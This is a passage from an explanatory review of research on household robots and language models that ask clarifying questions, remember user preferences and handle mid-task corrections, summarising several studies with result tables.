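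In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) used *reinforcement learning* to train a model to decide when to ask. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and receives a numerical reward. Their task, Ask-to-Act, takes place in simulated homes. The user wants a particular cup but says only "bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The robot has to find the cups, ask which one the user wants and deliver it. It can ask about an object's appearance, location or size, and a language model answers yes or no.

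The reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_1[\text{success}] + r_2[\text{subgoal}] + r_3[\text{useful question}] - r_4[\text{over budget}] - r_5$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The last term is a small penalty for every step, to discourage unnecessary ones. Another language model, which has access to the location of every object and the identity of the right cup, works out the subgoals and the useful questions. If four cups are on the same table, asking "is it the red cup?" earns a reward, but asking "is it on the table?" doesn't. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that could resolve the ambiguity.

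The researchers tested the model in 20 homes that it hadn't seen in training. The "harder tasks" had more similar objects to tell apart. "Questions" is the number asked divided by the minimum needed.

| Method | Success, familiar tasks | Questions | Success, harder tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with a text description of what the robot has seen, and examples | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
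| Small model, trained on example solutions | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Same small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o with a full text description of the home, and examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the small model's success rate, but the model still asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed. The version trained on example solutions asked fewer questions, and Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that this may explain its lower success rate. When the researchers removed the reward for useful questions and rewarded only subgoals and speed, success on the familiar tasks fell to 34.9%, and the model asked even more questions.

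Ramrakhya and colleagues also score efficiency by dividing each success by 1 plus the number of surplus, missing or irrelevant questions. A robot that succeeds after asking two necessary questions and two irrelevant ones scores 1/3. On the harder tasks, the trained model averaged 32.4% on this measure and GPT-4o with the partial description averaged 32.2%, so the trained model's higher success rate brought almost no gain in efficiency. In the simulation, the robot's movements never failed and the user never lost patience.

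*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) deals with requests such as "tidy the desk up", where the user may have a place in mind for every object. It shares only its name with the CLARA that Park and colleagues presented in 2023, which looks for disagreement among sampled plans. The newer system uses a chatbot to ask where things should go, for example whether books belong on the shelf or in a stack on the table. It then edits a photograph of the desk to show the result and asks the user to confirm it. She may spot a misplaced book in the picture that she would have missed in a long spoken summary.

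Six people tried CLARA, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a combination of the two on three scenes. They rated each from 1 to 5.

| System | "Reflects my original intention" | "Satisfied with the interaction" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone, no questions | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| CLARA's questions, Gemini's picture | 2.97 | 3.17 |
| CLARA | 2.90 | 3.37 |

Asking questions helped with both methods of making the picture, though the scores for intention stayed just below the middle of the scale. The study dates from early 2025 and had six participants, too few for precise comparisons. No robot moved anything, so the study tests only whether people recognise their wishes in a picture.

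### Should a robot ask as rarely as people do?

People often don't ask when an instruction is ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations from a building game in Minecraft. One player sees the target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who places the blocks. Experts had marked 16 places where a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the game. The human builders asked about none of them. Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, asked a relevant question about five, and other models asked about three at most.

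The builders often asked questions. The conversations contain 182 requests for clarification, often about missing details ("what color blocks?"), and 218 requests for confirmation. Builders commonly guessed, built and then asked "like that?" In one conversation, the architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder chose the wrong block, was told "not the one you just placed", fixed the mistake and asked for confirmation. Given the same instruction, one of the language models asked which of two readings the architect meant.

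The comparison overstates how readily the models ask questions, because they were prompted to include one whenever an instruction might be unclear. Madge and colleagues also didn't measure whether the questions would have helped. A question probably would have helped in one case, where a builder misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to rebuild a lot.

A robot shouldn't simply ask as rarely as the builders did. Their architect was watching, and a wrong block took only a few seconds to fix. Washing the wrong plate is a similarly small mistake, but running the dishwasher with a cast-iron pan inside can damage the pan. People are also better at guessing which object is meant. In the tests by Oyama and colleagues, a person in the robot's place did much better than the robot at finding vaguely described objects, so a robot that asks as rarely as a person will be wrong far more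 often.

The builders' "like that?" is still worth copying when the first move is visible and easy to undo. The robot can hold a plate over the dishwasher rack and ask "in here?" The woman can see at a glance which task, object and place the robot has chosen, and confirm with a nod.

Asking more questions wouldn't help if the robot asked about the wrong things. Hori, Suzuki and Ogata (2023), in *Interactively Robot Action Planning with Uncertainty Analysis and Active Questioning*, had GPT-4 look for gaps in its own cooking plans and ask about them. It asked 2.66 questions on average. For scrambled eggs, it asked about the type of egg, but a finished plan still lacked the number of eggs and the heat. Hori and colleagues note that the model asked about unimportant things and made assumptions about crucial ones. GPT-4 is now old, but counting questions wouldn't reveal this fault.

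Personal habits are a better reason to ask, because guessing them from general knowledge works badly. *Task Matters* (2025) studied this situation with 14 pairs of people, who organised a fridge and mixed cocktails. One member of each pair had to follow the other's habits and could learn them only by asking. A robot in a new home starts in much the same position, though it can also learn by looking in the cupboards.

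### How many questions people will put up with

There is little evidence on how patient people are with a robot's questions, and people disagree about when it should ask them. *EgoAsk* (2026) tested a system that learns where people keep things by asking them questions, either while they tidy or afterwards. One participant found "chatting while working quite pleasant" and felt more interrupted by questions at the end. Another called the many detailed questions "a bit disruptive". A third had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Others preferred to answer afterwards, sitting comfortably, even if remembering took some effort.

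In a second study, Kwon and colleagues compared two schedules for the robot's questions. The robot either searched for a long time and then asked several questions in a row, or searched briefly and then asked at regular intervals. Participants could do other work in the meantime, and they preferred the questions in one batch. This fits the complaints about interruption, but the participants were at a computer rather than handling dishes. Someone already talking to the robot at the sink may prefer to answer one question immediately instead of several later.

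These findings are a reason to let users choose when and how often a robot asks questions. One participant in *EgoAsk* wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Another wanted the timing to depend on the object, with no immediate questions about things that have a fixed place. A household could also choose how many questions to allow. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained versions of their model with different limits on questions, up to four more than the minimum, and success rose with the limit.

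### Remembering the answer

The surest way to ask less is to remember what people have said. TidyBot, a cleaning robot from 2023, used a language model to turn a few examples of where someone keeps things into general rules for putting objects away. Abugurain and Park (2024), in *Integrating Disambiguation and User Preferences into Large Language Models*, did something similar for a robot that moves between rooms. Their framework, from the KAUST university in Saudi Arabia, works in four steps:

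1. A classifier decides whether an instruction is ambiguous.
2. If it is, GPT-4 asks a question and rewrites the instruction with the answer.
3. GPT-4 checks whether the instruction depends on a personal preference, as "go to the room I like the most" does. It looks in its record of earlier conversations and asks only if the answer isn't there.
4. The system translates the result into a formal description of which places to visit and in what order, and plans a path.

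The classifier was right on 85% of 40 test sentences. Abugurain and Park don't give a comparable figure for the memory.

Their distinction between steps 2 and 3 is useful. If the user says "the green room" to explain where she wants the robot now, the robot has learned nothing about where she will want it tomorrow, but if she says it is her favourite room, the robot should remember that. Many replies could be read either way. "Not that cupboard" may mean that glasses don't belong there, or only that the cupboard is full tonight. When the difference matters, the robot can ask "just today, or always?"

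The robot should also repeat what it has stored. In *EgoAsk*, the system answered "Okay, I've remembered it," and one participant objected: "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." If the robot says "I'll keep your glasses on the top shelf from now on," the user can correct a mistake before the robot starts repeating it.

Stored answers can go out of date. If a household has, say, a 5% chance each month of moving its glasses to another cupboard, the chance that a year-old answer about where they are still holds is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. An answer about what a pan is made of will stay true. A robot therefore needs to record the date of each answer and have some idea of how fast that kind of fact changes. Otherwise it may rely on outdated answers, and the mistake will be hard to notice because having a stored answer stops the robot from asking the question that would reveal the change.

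*PARAssist* (2026) uses a person's recent requests and actions to fill gaps in a new request. In its trials, a university receptionist asked a robot to make an announcement but didn't name the classroom. In one scenario, she had asked for help only when a job meant a long walk, and the robot chose the distant classroom. In the other, she had asked for help only when a job required remembering the timetable, and the robot announced a schedule change in a different room. The receptionist was a member of the research team, and each pattern rested on only two requests and two actions of her own. Two requests could easily be a coincidence, so a home robot would need more evidence before it dropped a preference that someone had stated outright.

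One person's answer may also not apply to another. Abugurain and Park treat preferences as specific to one user, so in a shared home the robot has to know who is speaking and then decide whose preference counts. How much room to leave when passing depends on the person nearby, and how strong to make the coffee depends on who will drink it. Where the glasses go affects everyone, and a child's request to put them on a low shelf may conflict with a parent's. Averaging the two preferences wouldn't resolve the conflict, so the robot should ask unless the family has given it a rule. The robot should remember that the pan rusts no matter who is speaking, because that is a fact about the pan and not a preference.

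### "Use another cup": corrections in mid-task

Some misunderstandings will show only when the robot moves, however good its questions are. A correction usually changes only one part of the interpretation (g, S, θ). "Use another cup" changes the objects S, "slower" changes the parameters θ, and "no, dry them" changes the goal g. The robot has to work out which part the person wants to change, what it has already done, and which later steps still make sense.

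Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, collected 484 instructions to a virtual household robot, including interruptions. A language model turns each instruction into a list of actions. It receives the previous plan and the status of each step (succeeded, failed or not started). It also receives the objects in view, in the gripper or mentioned in the conversation so far, and a few similar examples with the right answers.

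In one exchange, the user asks the robot to move an egg to the counter. When the robot reaches the counter with the egg, the user writes "actually take it to the pot". The model's new plan has the right destination but starts by picking up the egg, which is already in the gripper.

The table shows how often two models produced exactly the right actions, given ten examples.

| When the user spoke | Instructions | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 (4B) |
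|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of a session | 74 | 58% | 62% |
| After a plan had finished | 246 | 74% | 71% |
| After a plan had failed at its last step | 37 | 78% | 60% |
| Before the first step of a new plan | 50 | 68% | 42% |
| During a plan, after a successful step | 39 | 50% | 50% |
| During a plan, after a failed step | 38 | 42% | 30% |

GPT-5 mini was right 67% of the time overall but no more than half the time when a user spoke during a plan. The scoring was strict. It rightly counted picking up the wrong one of two potatoes as an error, but it might also have counted a different list of actions that does the same job. The percentages in the last two rows are rough because each row has fewer than 40 instructions.

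Stoyanchev and colleagues let the models write "continue" in place of the remaining steps of the old plan, which ordinary software then filled in. If the robot is making coffee and the user sees that the cup is dirty, the model only has to write the steps for washing it and then "continue". When GPT-5 mini had to write out every step, its accuracy fell from 50% to 24% after a successful step and from 42% to 33% after a failed one. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in reconstructing the rest of the plan.

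The users were four of the researchers, who typed their instructions, and the simulation paused after every action so they could interrupt. In a real kitchen, untrained people speak while the arm is moving. The robot would have to stop on hearing "no" or "wait", before working out what the rest of the sentence meant.

The correction "another cup" may fit several cups, since it rules out only the one in the gripper. The robot can take the nearest clean one if any will do, or ask the user if it has reason to think she wants a particular one. If it has already poured the coffee, it also has to decide what to do with the coffee. It shouldn't avoid the first cup permanently, because she may have rejected it only for being dirty.
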